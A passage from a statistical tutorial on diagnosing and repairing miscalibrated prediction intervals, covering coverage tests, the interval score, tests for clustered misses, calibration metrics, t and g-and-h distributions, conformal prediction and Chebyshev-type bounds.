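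The groups must depend only on what the forecaster knew beforehand. If the shop tested its intervals on the weeks with the highest demand, it would find many misses above the upper limit even if every interval were correct.

Small groups give imprecise estimates of coverage. With 50 cases, the margin of error around 95% is 6 percentage points. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, at least one group will fail 64% of the time even when nothing is wrong. A group that fails again on new data is much stronger evidence of a real problem.

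### What the pattern of misses reveals

The table shows the coverage that different faults would produce in a very long record. The skewed example uses the shop's lognormal demand from earlier.

| Fault | Within 1 standard deviation | Within 1.96 | Within 3 | Misses above / below at 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 95.0% | 99.7% | 2.5% / 2.5% |
| Forecast too low by half a standard deviation | 62.5% | 92.1% | 99.4% | 7.2% / 0.7% |
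| True standard deviation 1.3 times the stated one | 55.8% | 86.8% | 97.9% | 6.6% / 6.6% |
| True standard deviation 0.8 times the stated one | 78.9% | 98.6% | 99.98% | 0.7% / 0.7% |
| Heavy tails (ν = 5) | 74.7% | 94.7% | 98.8% | 2.6% / 2.6% |
| Skewed demand | 70.1% | 95.5% | 99.2% | 4.1% / 0.4% |

Too many observations outside the interval at every coverage level, split evenly between above and below, suggest that the standard deviation is understated. Too few outside at every level suggest that it is overstated. Coverage that is too high at the 68% level but too low at the 99% level suggests heavy tails.

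Misses mostly on one side suggest bias or skewness. To tell which, the shop can compare the shares of outcomes more than one standard deviation above and below the forecast. In the biased example, 30.9% lie above and 6.7% below. In the skewed example, the shares are almost equal, at 15.1% and 14.8%, because moderate skewness barely affects the balance at one standard deviation. A more direct check is the average forecast error, which should be close to zero if the forecast of the mean is right, however skewed the errors are.

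Real records often have more than one fault, as the computer-processor data that Papadopoulos tested did. When they do, the forecaster should correct the centre and scale before recalculating the standardised errors and looking at their shape.

### Quantile plots and transform histograms

A quantile plot compares all the standardised errors with the normal curve. The forecaster sorts the n errors and plots the i-th smallest against Φ⁻¹((i − ½)/n), which is roughly the value it should have if the errors are standard normal. In that case, the points lie close to the line through the origin with slope 1.

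A forecast that is too low by half a standard deviation raises the whole line on the plot by 0.5. If the true standard deviation is 1.3 times the stated one, the slope is 1.3. A non-normal error distribution bends the line. Heavy tails make it too flat in the middle and too steep at both ends, while a long upper tail lifts both ends above the straight line.

The end points are the least reliable. The largest of 1,000 normal errors should be near 3.3, but in 95% of records that size it will fall between 2.7 and 4.1. With ν = 5, the largest error would typically be above 5.

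The probability integral transform also works when the predictive distribution isn't normal. For each case, the forecaster calculates the probability that the distribution gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the shop forecast a mean of 100 units with a standard deviation of 10 and then sold 108, the transform is Φ(0.8) = 0.79. When the predictive distributions are right, a tenth of outcomes fall below their 10% quantiles, another tenth between their 10% and 20% quantiles, and so on, so a histogram of the transforms should be flat.

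An understated standard deviation makes the histogram U-shaped, because too many outcomes fall in the tails of their forecast distributions. An overstated one produces a hump in the middle. A biased forecast makes the bars rise or fall from left to right.

Heavy tails are easy to misread in this histogram. With ν = 5, the right variance and ten bars, the two middle bars each contain 12.2% of cases and the two end bars each contain 8.0%. Overstating the standard deviation by about 10% would give a similar hump. The extra misses are all in the outer 0.5% at each end, and the bars are too wide to show them. The forecaster would see them in a quantile plot or by counting outcomes more than three standard deviations from the forecast.

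Random variation also makes the bars uneven. With 200 cases and ten bars, the expected count is 20 per bar, but counts from about 12 to 28 are unremarkable.

### Normality tests and coverage tests

Normality tests in standard software, such as the Shapiro–Wilk test, check whether the errors fit some normal curve, whatever its mean and standard deviation. Coverage, however, depends on the particular mean and standard deviation that the forecaster stated.

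Errors can therefore pass a normality test even when the interval has poor coverage. Suppose the standardised errors are normal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. They are no more likely to fail the test than any other normal errors, yet the 95% interval covers only 66% of outcomes. Conversely, a test on 1,000 errors with ν = 5 would almost certainly reject normality, although the 95% interval has nearly the right coverage.

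Jacobs and colleagues, who published the 33 materials datasets, took calibration to mean that the standardised errors follow a standard normal curve. Pernot objects that very few of the datasets would then count as calibrated. Pernot's definition requires only that the standardised errors have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, whatever their shape, which is enough for the stated standard deviations to be right. That suits a forecaster who publishes only standard deviations, but a 99.9% interval based on the normal curve also requires the errors to be normally distributed, at least in the tails.

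### The interval score

Coverage doesn't measure how wide an interval is or how far outside it an outcome falls. In the online tutorial's six forecasts, the only miss was an outcome of 37,463, which was 57 below the lower limit of 37,520. A miss by 10,000 would have reduced coverage by the same amount.

Coverage is also easy to manipulate. Suppose a forecaster gives the shop an interval of 0 to 1,000 units in 19 weeks out of 20, and 0 to 1 in the twentieth. Demand is always inside the wide interval and never inside the narrow one, so coverage is exactly 95%, but the forecasts are useless.

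The interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, combines width and misses into one number. For an interval from l to u with coverage level p, it is

(u − l) + (2/(1 − p)) × overshoot

where the overshoot is the distance from the outcome to the nearest limit if the outcome is outside the interval, and zero otherwise. Lower scores are better. At the 95% level the multiplier is 40, so the tutorial's miss scores 20,705 for the width plus 40 × 57 for the overshoot, or 22,985.

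If demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the correct 95% interval, 100 ± 19.6, scores 46.8 on average, while the manipulated forecasts average about 1,150.

With this multiplier, a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting honest limits. Raising the upper limit by one unit adds 1 to the score every week but takes 40 off in each week when demand is well above the limit. Raising it therefore lowers the average score as long as demand exceeds the limit more than once in 40 weeks, so the best upper limit is the 97.5% quantile. By the same argument, the best lower limit is the 2.5% quantile.

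The score can also distinguish between intervals that achieve the same stated coverage. The seaside shop's demand had a standard deviation of 5 in dry weeks and 13.2 in stormy ones, with both equally common. A single interval of ±21.7 covers 95% of all weeks and scores 54.5. Using ±9.8 for dry weeks and ±25.9 for stormy ones also covers 95%, but gives a better score of 42.5.

The score can detect skewness that total coverage misses. For the supplier's exponential delays, the Gaussian interval covers 94.8% and scores 5.99, while the interval between the true quantiles covers 95% and scores 4.68.

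Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, prove that this is essentially the only suitable score for equal-tailed intervals that treats both sides alike and stays the same when forecasts and outcomes shift by the same constant. They also show that, for the kinds of distributions that matter in practice, no score can reward forecasters for reporting the shortest interval. The shortest interval for the supplier's delay, 0 to 3.00 days, would score 5.00, worse than the equal-tailed interval. Anyone who uses the score should therefore ask forecasters for equal-tailed intervals.

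The interval score doesn't identify the cause of a problem. It also has the same unit as the target, so a score for wind power isn't comparable with one for shop sales. It is most useful for comparing two methods on the same cases. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) uses it to compare methods for putting an interval around an observed proportion, and empirical coverage is one such proportion.

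### Clustered misses in time series

Banks check their value-at-risk limits by counting the days on which losses exceed them. The standard test of that count comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. For x misses in n periods and a stated miss rate q, it uses the statistic

2[x ln(x/(nq)) + (n − x) ln((n − x)/(n(1 − q)))]

This statistic measures how much better the observed miss rate fits the record than the stated rate does. If the stated rate is right, it exceeds 3.84 (1.96²) in about 5% of long records. The shop's 18 misses in 200 weeks give 5.5, so the test rejects 95% coverage, as the Wilson interval did.

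The test is weak when misses are rare. With a 1% limit and 250 trading days, a bank should average 2.5 misses, and it passes with anything from one to six. A bank whose true miss rate was 2%, twice the stated rate, would pass about three times out of four. The Basle Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, acknowledges that results between clear success and clear failure are inconclusive on their own.

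Kupiec's test also ignores the order of the misses. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, criticised earlier work for checking only average coverage and assuming a constant error variance even where it clearly changed. If the standard deviation used to build the intervals doesn't adjust to such changes, misses cluster in turbulent periods and are rare in calm ones.

Christoffersen's test compares the miss rate just after a miss with the miss rate just after a covered outcome. Suppose a second shop has exactly 10 misses in 200 weeks, and three of them come the week after another miss. The miss rate is then 30% after a miss and 3.7% after a covered week. The test uses a likelihood-ratio statistic like Kupiec's to compare the fit of two separate rates with that of a single common rate. Here the statistic is 7.2, well above the 3.84 cutoff, so the misses are probably not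 independent.

*A likelihood ratio and Markov chain‐based method to evaluate density forecasting* explains that the two statistics can be added to test coverage and independence jointly. The limit for the sum is 5.99. The second shop's coverage is exactly 95%, so Kupiec's statistic is zero, but the sum is still 7.2 and the shop fails the joint test.

Clustering matters because the harm from consecutive misses can add up. A shop can replace its reserve stock after one bad week but may run out after three in a row, and a bank has less capital to absorb each successive loss. After a miss, the second shop's "95%" interval has only 70% coverage. The remedy is to let the standard deviation respond to recent errors rather than to widen every interval.

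The test looks back only one period, so it can fail to detect other patterns, such as misses every December. It can also raise false alarms for forecasts several steps ahead, because errors from overlapping forecasts are correlated even when the model is right. A forecaster who predicts five weeks ahead every week can avoid this by testing every fifth forecast.

### Comparisons of calibration metrics

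Machine-learning researchers often summarise the quality of stated uncertainties in a single number, but the result depends heavily on the metric they choose. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) compared such metrics on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. When they applied four recalibration methods to the models for the real data, at least one metric improved while another got worse for nearly every combination of dataset and method. A researcher could therefore make almost any method look successful by choosing the metric after seeing the results.

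To find out which metrics were right, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated predictions with correct standard deviations, then deliberately distorted the means or standard deviations. Two metrics detected the damage most reliably, given enough data:

- The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) sorts cases into bins by stated standard deviation. In each bin it takes the relative difference between the root mean square error and the root mean square stated standard deviation, then averages these differences.
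- The coverage width-based criterion (CWC) is the average interval width, divided by the range of the target. If coverage is below the stated level, a penalty multiplies it by 1 + e^(50 × shortfall).

They recommend ENCE because CWC needs an arbitrary penalty constant (here 50) and checks only one coverage level. They also advise using at least 500 to 1,000 cases.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the interval score and similar scores because it counted a distortion as detected only if the metric changed by more than 3%, and a small percentage change in a score can reflect a substantial loss of coverage. With normal errors, for example, understating the standard deviation by 10% raises the miss rate of a 95% interval from 5% to 7.8% but its expected interval score by only 2.2%.

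CWC has more serious faults than its arbitrary constant. The penalty at least doubles the score whenever coverage drops below the target, and the coverage of a correct 95% interval does so by chance in about four out of ten records of 200 cases. Because the penalty multiplies the width, intervals of zero width get a perfect score of zero even if they cover nothing.

Harris and colleagues note that ENCE is sensitive to outliers and that, for well-calibrated predictions, it grows with the square root of the number of bins. With 1,000 normal errors and correct standard deviations, it averages about 0.06 with ten bins and 0.11 with forty. Because a good model has no fixed value to reach, ENCE can compare models on the same data and bins but can't show that any of them is well calibrated. It also compares only variances, so it can't detect a wrong tail shape if the standard deviations are right.

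Pernot expects heavy tails to make ENCE unreliable, since a few huge errors can dominate the mean square in a bin. When he tested two simpler variance-based metrics, both meant to check average calibration, they gave opposite results on five of nine datasets. He considers prediction intervals or full distributions the most promising alternative to standard deviations. In his later study, he could test 95% coverage on 23 of the 33 materials datasets, compared with 17 for the better of the two variance-based metrics. The coverage test and that metric agreed on 13 of those 17.

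Harris and colleagues found that the best method for estimating uncertainty in blood pressure depended on the metric and on whether they assessed all cases together or in smaller groups. They recommend reading coverage alongside average interval width, and suggest checking coverage at one and two standard deviations. For a doctor treating one patient, the reliability of that patient's interval matters most, but Harris and colleagues know of no robust metric for it. A single outcome falls either inside or outside its interval, so estimating coverage requires pooling that patient with others.

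## Choosing a replacement for the Gaussian critical value

After identifying how an interval fails and recentring the forecast if it is biased, the forecaster can choose a replacement for the Gaussian critical value. The options below are ordered from the one that assumes most about the errors to inequalities that assume almost nothing about their shape. Weaker assumptions generally require more data or wider intervals.

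### Rescaling the standard deviation

The simplest repair is the rescaling described earlier, which keeps k = 1.96 and multiplies every stated standard deviation by the standard deviation of the standardised errors on new data. Estimating this single factor doesn't take much data; with 200 roughly normal errors, its standard error is about 5%.

Rescaling the standard deviation is enough if the same factor suits every kind of case and the normal curve is accurate at the published coverage level. Symmetric errors with moderately heavy tails meet the second condition at 95% but not at 99.9%. If the errors follow a Student t distribution with ν = 5, the forecaster would have to inflate a correct standard deviation by 62% to get 99.9% coverage, which would make the 95% interval cover 99.1% of outcomes.

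Some forecasters choose the scale by coverage instead. *A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers* assumes normal errors and takes the standard deviation from residuals in a rolling window. For each model, it uses the shortest window that gave the 95% interval at least 95% coverage in training. The paper's charts show 90% intervals, so the method still relies on the normal curve to convert from 95% to 90%. If the errors had ν = 5, the 90% intervals would be about 7% too wide.

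A cruder approach is to double the interval. In *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, a post for a graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) complains that forecasters almost always assume Gaussian data, estimate a variance and report plus or minus two sigma. He argues that the resulting probability depends on a chain of modelling decisions that nobody can verify, so good engineers double their error bars.

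Doubling a 95% interval raises k to 3.92. If the errors are normal and the standard deviation was already right, the new interval misses about once in 11,000 cases and is twice as wide as necessary. If the errors are normal but the standard deviation was half the true value, doubling gives exactly 95% coverage. Doubling would also have worked fairly well on Gardner's business and economic series, where the mixture that reproduced his results implies coverage of about 94%. It is a suitable rule of thumb for forecasters with no record of past errors, while those who have a record can use it to measure how much to widen the interval.

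Recht's doubt about verification is strongest for forecasts like his example, a 95% range for economic growth in the first quarter of 2027. Quarterly forecasts produce only 100 outcomes in 25 years, so an estimate of 95% coverage has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and the economy changes in the meantime. A shop that forecasts many products every week can check its average coverage within months, but it can't verify the probability for any single week.

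Recht also questions what an interval is for. He doesn't see how error bars on growth would change policy, and thinks people would rather know what to do if the forecast is wrong. The shop's upper limit, by contrast, determines how much stock to order.

### Student's t and skewed families

If the scale is right but the tails are too heavy, the forecaster can replace the normal curve with a t distribution. For a standard deviation s, the interval extends k·s on each side, where

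k = t · √((ν − 2)/ν)

and t is the two-sided critical value from a t table with ν degrees of freedom.

| Error distribution | k for 68.27% | k for 95% | k for 99% | k for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 1.96 | 2.58 | 3.29 |
| t, ν = 10 | 0.94 | 1.99 | 2.83 | 4.10 |
| t, ν = 5 | 0.86 | 1.99 | 3.12 | 5.32 |
| t, ν = 3 | 0.69 | 1.84 | 3.37 | 7.46 |

Replacing the Gaussian critical value is hardly worthwhile at 95%. At 99.9% it matters a great deal, but so does the estimate of ν, since raising ν from 4 to 6 lowers the multiplier from 6.1 to 4.9. If the true ν is 5, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 with 200 errors and about 0.8 with 1,000.

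Many software packages use a scale parameter for the t distribution that is smaller than the standard deviation. For ν = 5 and a standard deviation of 10, the scale is 7.75, and the 95% interval extends 2.571 × 7.75 = 19.9 on each side. A user who enters 10 as the scale gets an interval that extends 25.7 on each side, which is 29% too wide.

In 2025, Statnett, which operates Norway's electricity grid, described switching from a normal distribution to a t distribution for the intervals around its electricity consumption forecasts. Its model predicts consumption in five zones, up to two hours ahead in five-minute steps. The old intervals used a normal distribution centred on zero with the standard deviation of past errors. Statnett estimated the t distribution's centre, scale and ν by matching its cumulative curve to the sorted errors. Fitting to a histogram would have required choosing a bin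 width and been more sensitive to outliers.

To compare the two, Statnett counted how often consumption fell below the predicted 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles in each zone and at each horizon. The t distribution came closer to the targets overall. The heavier tails may not explain all of the improvement, because the t distribution could also shift its centre to correct a bias, while the normal one could not. The test also included no percentiles beyond the 5th and 95th. With ν = 5 the correct multiplier there is 1.56 instead of 1.645, so a better fit at those percentiles is weak evidence of a better fit for a 99.9% interval.

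The sign of the errors matters when their distribution is not centred on zero. If their quantiles will be added to a new forecast, the errors should be defined as outcome minus forecast. Statnett's sample code defines them as forecast minus outcome, so adding their quantiles would move the interval in the wrong direction and double the bias instead of removing it.

A parametric model can also let the centre and scale vary from case to case. *From biased point forecasts of electricity demand to accurate predictive distributions* (Chęć, Uniejewski and Weron, 2026) does this for hourly electricity demand in Germany, Poland and New England. It uses normal, Student's t and Johnson's SU distributions, the last of which allows skewness as well as heavy tails. The centre, and in some versions the scale, depends on earlier demand, temperature and the day of the week.

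On data from the end of 2020 to the end of 2025, these models consistently beat common alternatives, including quantiles of past errors and conformal prediction. Letting the skewness and tail parameters vary between cases as well brought no further improvement, so for those markets, modelling the changing centre and scale evidently mattered more than modelling a changing shape. Chęć and colleagues fitted the distributions to four years of data, which many forecasters don't have.

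#### Unequal multipliers from the g-and-h distribution

For skewed errors, the upper and lower limits need different multipliers. John Tukey's g-and-h distribution produces them by transforming a standard normal variable z:

τ(z) = ((e^(gz) − 1)/g) · e^(hz²/2)

The parameter g controls skewness and h controls the weight of the tails. If both are zero, τ(z) = z. Because τ(z) always increases with z, applying it to a normal quantile gives the corresponding quantile of the new distribution. A 95% interval therefore runs from μ + σ·τ(−1.96) to μ + σ·τ(1.96), where μ is the median and σ is a scale parameter that generally differs from the standard deviation.

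The shop's lognormal demand from earlier is a special case with μ = 96.9, σ = 24.2, g = 0.25 and h = 0. The multipliers −1.55 and 2.53 give the same limits as the logarithmic method, 59.4 and 158.2. Raising h to 0.1 scales both multipliers by 1.21 and widens the interval to 51.4–171.2. At the 99.9% level the factor is 1.72, so h stretches the far tails most.

Guillaumin and Efremova (2024), in *Tukey g-and-h neural network regression for non-Gaussian data*, trained a neural network to predict all four parameters for each case. In a simulation with t-distributed outcomes, the fitted curves still matched the true shape better than a Gaussian network's. They warn that strong skewness can make the equal-tailed interval unreasonably wide, and suggest the shortest interval instead. The intervals also omit uncertainty in the network's own parameters.

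### Quantiles of past errors

A forecaster who doesn't trust any named distribution can take the limits from past errors. For a 95% interval, this means adding the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the errors to the forecast. If the noise varies between cases, the forecaster can instead multiply the quantiles of the standardised errors by each new case's standard deviation.

This method sets the upper and lower multipliers separately. In the shop's 200 test weeks, 15 standardised errors were above 1.96, but only about five should lie above the 97.5% quantile, so the upper multiplier must be larger than 1.96. Only three errors were below −1.96, so the lower multiplier is slightly smaller than 1.96 in size. The method corrects centre, scale and shape together if future errors resemble past ones.

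Basing prediction intervals on past forecast errors has a long history outside business forecasting. Kaack and colleagues note that meteorologists use past errors to draw the "cone of uncertainty" around a hurricane's predicted track. In their own energy data, however, a normal curve scaled to past errors usually did better than the quantiles of those errors.

That is not surprising with about 30 errors per horizon. If the next error is equally likely to take any of the 31 possible ranks, it has a 2 in 31 chance of being the new largest or smallest, so even the full range of past errors covers only 93.5% of outcomes on average. Raw quantiles cannot extend beyond that range as a normal curve does.

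Estimating quantiles from the ranked errors also takes more data. If the errors are normal, matching the precision of an estimate based on the mean and standard deviation takes about 2.4 times as many errors for the 97.5% quantile, and about 25 times as many for the upper limit of a 99.9% interval.

Dewolf and colleagues explain that random forests can supply these errors without a separate test set, because the forecaster can predict each case using only the trees that did not train on it. The quantiles of these "out-of-bag" errors then set the interval's limits.

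### Split conformal prediction

Taking the 95% quantile of a finite set of errors gives slightly less than 95% coverage on average. Split conformal prediction corrects this by choosing a slightly higher rank. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version that keeps the familiar form of mean plus or minus k standard deviations:

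1. Fit the model for the mean and standard deviation, then collect n calibration cases that the model has not seen.
2. Divide the absolute error in each calibration case by its stated standard deviation.
3. Sort the results from smallest to largest and use the one with rank ⌈(n + 1)p⌉ as k, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 200 calibration cases and p = 0.95, (n + 1)p is 190.95, which rounds up to 191. Ranking the standardised errors from smallest to largest in absolute value, k is the 191st, or the tenth largest. The shop had 18 standardised errors above 1.96 in absolute value, so the tenth largest, its new k, is also above 1.96. The shop now needs data from new weeks to test this k.

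The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the new standardised error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 201. The chance that it is no larger than the 191st calibration value is 191/201, or 95.02%. This holds no matter how wrong the model's means and standard deviations are, although a bad model gives intervals too wide to be useful.

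The rank can't exceed n, so (n + 1)p must be at most n, which means n must be at least p/(1 − p). For 95% coverage that is 0.95/0.05 = 19 cases, and for 99.9% it is 0.999/0.001 = 999. With fewer cases, the method can guarantee its coverage only by returning an infinite interval.

These minimum numbers give unstable intervals because k is the largest standardised error. With 19 cases, about one calibration set in seven produces a "95%" interval that covers less than 90% of future cases. With 999 cases, about one in seven produces a "99.9%" interval that misses more than twice as often as stated. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which typically keeps a 90% interval's coverage between 88% and 92%.

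Exchangeability holds when cases are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. It fails if demand becomes more volatile after the calibration period, and no choice of rank compensates for that. The guarantee is also only marginal, so coverage can differ between groups.

Angelopoulos and Bates prefer to start from a model that predicts the quantiles directly, because a standard deviation need not have a fixed relation to them. Conformalised quantile regression measures how far each calibration outcome lies outside the predicted limits, with a negative distance for outcomes inside them. It then moves both limits outwards by the distance with the required rank, or inwards if that distance is negative.

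The choice of method affects individual intervals even when average coverage is similar. Statnett (2026) compared resampled residuals, conformal prediction, quantile regression and Bayesian neural networks for forecasting flows of balancing power over high-voltage interconnectors, and found that the intervals "differ wildly" in how they respond to the data.

### A separate guarantee for each tail

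The standard conformal method ranks errors by absolute size, so it ignores their direction. For the supplier's exponential delays, with mean and standard deviation both one day, it would give k = 2.00 with plenty of data. The 95% interval would run from −1.00 to 3.00 days. Total coverage would be 95%, but every miss would be a delivery later than the upper limit.

In *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (June 2026), Cuonzo and Deliu propose a remedy that keeps the sign of each error and calibrates the two limits separately, each with its own permitted miss rate. An ordinary 95% interval allows 2.5% at each limit, but an investor who fears losses more than missed gains could allow 1% below and 4% above.

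Splitting the misses this way roughly doubles the minimum number of calibration cases.

| Coverage level | Minimum cases, one symmetric multiplier | Minimum cases, 2 separate limits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 | 39 |
| 99% | 99 | 199 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1,999 |

Cuonzo and Deliu compared their method with standard conformal prediction and with a Gaussian benchmark, the predicted mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations. Each simulated series had 3,000 observations, and they repeated each test 500 times. The table gives the results for independent observations and a 90% target, with unscaled errors for both conformal methods.

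| Errors | Method | Coverage | Misses below | Misses above | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Gaussian | 89.8% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 3.28 |
| Normal | Standard conformal | 90.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 3.34 |
| Normal | Tail-specific | 90.4% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 3.35 |
| t, ν = 5 | Gaussian | 91.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.23 |
| t, ν = 5 | Standard conformal | 90.3% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 4.12 |
| t, ν = 5 | Tail-specific | 90.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.15 |
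| Skewed t | Gaussian | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 3.02 |
| Skewed t | Standard conformal | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 2.29 |
| Skewed t | Tail-specific | 91.1% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.63 |

With normal errors, all three methods worked, and the tail-specific intervals were only 2% wider than the Gaussian ones. With skewed errors, the Gaussian interval covered too much overall, so standard conformal prediction narrowed it. This raised misses below the lower limit, the dangerous side, from 6.3% to 9.5%. The tail-specific interval brought the miss rate in each tail below the 5% maximum. It was 15% wider than the standard conformal interval. It was still 13% narrower than the Gaussian one, because it extended less far on the side where almost no outcomes fell.

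One version of the tail-specific method did badly because it set negative distances to zero, so it could move the Gaussian limits outward but never inward. With skewed errors, its upper limit covered every outcome and the mean width was 3.36. Keeping the negative distances solved the problem.

For time series, Cuonzo and Deliu combine their method with adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021. After each outcome, this method changes the miss rate a used for the next interval:

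next a = a + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.475 percentage points, which widens the next interval. Each covered outcome raises it by 0.025 points, so 19 covered outcomes cancel one miss.

The long-run miss rate converges to the target even when the data are not exchangeable, but the guarantee takes effect slowly. Starting from a working rate of 5%, the proven bound on the gap between actual and target miss rates is 19 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and one point after about 19,000. The method did much better than this bound in the simulations. With skewed and strongly autocorrelated data, the tail-specific intervals missed 4.9% of outcomes on each side.

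Cuonzo and Deliu also tested the methods on three exchange-traded funds, with a 10% limit on outcomes below the interval. Standard conformal intervals and a t-based volatility model missed too often on the low side, while the tail-specific intervals came closest to the target. Neither this test nor the 90% simulations show how the tail-specific method would perform at 99.9%.

### Inequalities that hold for any shape

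If the forecaster knows the mean and standard deviation but little about the shape, an inequality can still guarantee coverage. Chebyshev's follows from the definition of variance. Every outcome at least k standard deviations from the mean has a squared deviation of at least k²σ². If a share q of outcomes lies that far out, they alone contribute at least q·k²σ² to the variance. The total is σ², so q is at most 1/k². Setting this equal to the permitted miss rate, 1 − p, gives

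k = 1/√(1 − p)

For 95% coverage, k is 1/√0.05 ≈ 4.47. *A Course on Elementary Probability Theory* (2017) derives the same interval and notes that it may be less precise than users need. Only an unusual distribution requires this width, one with 95% of outcomes exactly at the mean and the rest at the two limits.

A distribution with a single peak can't pile up probability at the limits like that. Its density never rises again on the way out, so outcomes beyond a limit have to spread further, which uses up more of the variance. The Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality turns this into a bound of 4/(9k²) on the miss rate for k above 1.63, so

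k = 2/(3√(1 − p))

or 2.98 for 95% coverage. In the worst case, 85% of outcomes sit practically at the mean and the other 15% spread evenly out to 4.47 standard deviations on either side. A third of that 15%, or 5% of all outcomes, lies beyond 2.98. Pukelsheim (1994), in *The Three Sigma Rule*, gives a short proof and uses it to justify the rule that three standard deviations contain at least 95% of outcomes. The exact bound on misses is 4/81, or 4.9%. Skewed distributions qualify as long as they have one peak, but the shop's two-peaked demand does not.

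For a single upper or lower limit, Cantelli's inequality bounds the miss rate by 1/(1 + k²). For coverage p, this gives k = √(p/(1 − p)), or 4.36 at 95%. A shop that knew only the mean and standard deviation of demand would need 143.6 units to be sure of meeting it in 95% of weeks, compared with 116.4 if demand were normally distributed.

| Coverage level | Normal | t, ν = 5 | One peak (Vysochanskij–Petunin) | Any shape (Chebyshev) | Any shape, one limit only (Cantelli) |
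|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.64 | 1.56 | 2.11 | 3.16 | 3.00 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 1.99 | 2.98 | 4.47 | 4.36 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 3.12 | 6.67 | 10.0 | 9.95 |
| 99.9% | 3.29 | 5.32 | 21.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

At 99.9% coverage, these bounds give intervals too wide for almost any practical purpose. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) extends the two-sided bounds to intervals that reach further on one side of the mean than the other.

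All three inequalities require the true mean and variance, so they protect against a wrong distribution shape but not a wrong standard deviation. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the stated one, the Chebyshev and Vysochanskij–Petunin limits on the miss rate both grow by a factor of 1.5², from 5% to 11.25%. Gardner's Chebyshev intervals reached their target only because their extra width happened to offset standard deviations that were too small.

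*Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* (2015) warns that putting poor estimates into Chebyshev's formula can give unreliable results. It builds on a 1984 version by John Saw and colleagues that bounds the next observation using the sample's own mean and standard deviation. This version needs only slightly more width than Chebyshev's formula with the true values. With 19 independent observations from one distribution, 4.59 sample standard deviations are enough for 95% coverage, averaged over samples. The bound doesn't correct for a standard deviation computed from residuals that understate the errors on new data.

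### From fault to remedy

The table matches the faults that the tests can reveal to the repairs above.

| Diagnosed fault | Remedy | Data needed | Effect on width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error clearly different from zero | Add the mean past error to the forecast | Enough errors for the bias to exceed σ/√m, where m is their number | None |
| Too many or too few misses at every level | Multiply the standard deviation by that of the standardised errors | About 50 errors for 10% precision, 200 for 5% | Changes by the same factor |
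| Coverage differs between kinds of case | Separate or case-by-case standard deviations | About 40 errors per group | Wider for noisy cases, narrower for quiet ones |
| Heavy tails, coverage level of 99% or more | Student's t | Several hundred errors to estimate ν | With ν = 5, 21% wider at 99% and 62% at 99.9% |
| Skewness of a familiar form | Logarithms or a g-and-h distribution | Several hundred errors if the shape must be estimated | Similar when skewness is mild, but the interval shifts |
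| Skewness of unknown form | Tail-specific conformal limits | At least 39 cases at 95% and 1,999 at 99.9% | 13% narrower than Gaussian in the skewed simulation |
| Symmetric errors of unknown shape | Split conformal prediction | At least 19 cases at 95% and 999 at 99.9%, preferably 1,000 or more | About 2% wider than Gaussian if the errors are in fact normal |
| Misses cluster in time | A standard deviation that follows recent errors, or adaptive conformal inference | A long, continuous record | Wider after misses, narrower in calm periods |
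| Unknown shape and no record of errors, but a known variance | Vysochanskij–Petunin for one peak, otherwise Chebyshev | None beyond the mean and variance | 52% or 128% wider at 95% |
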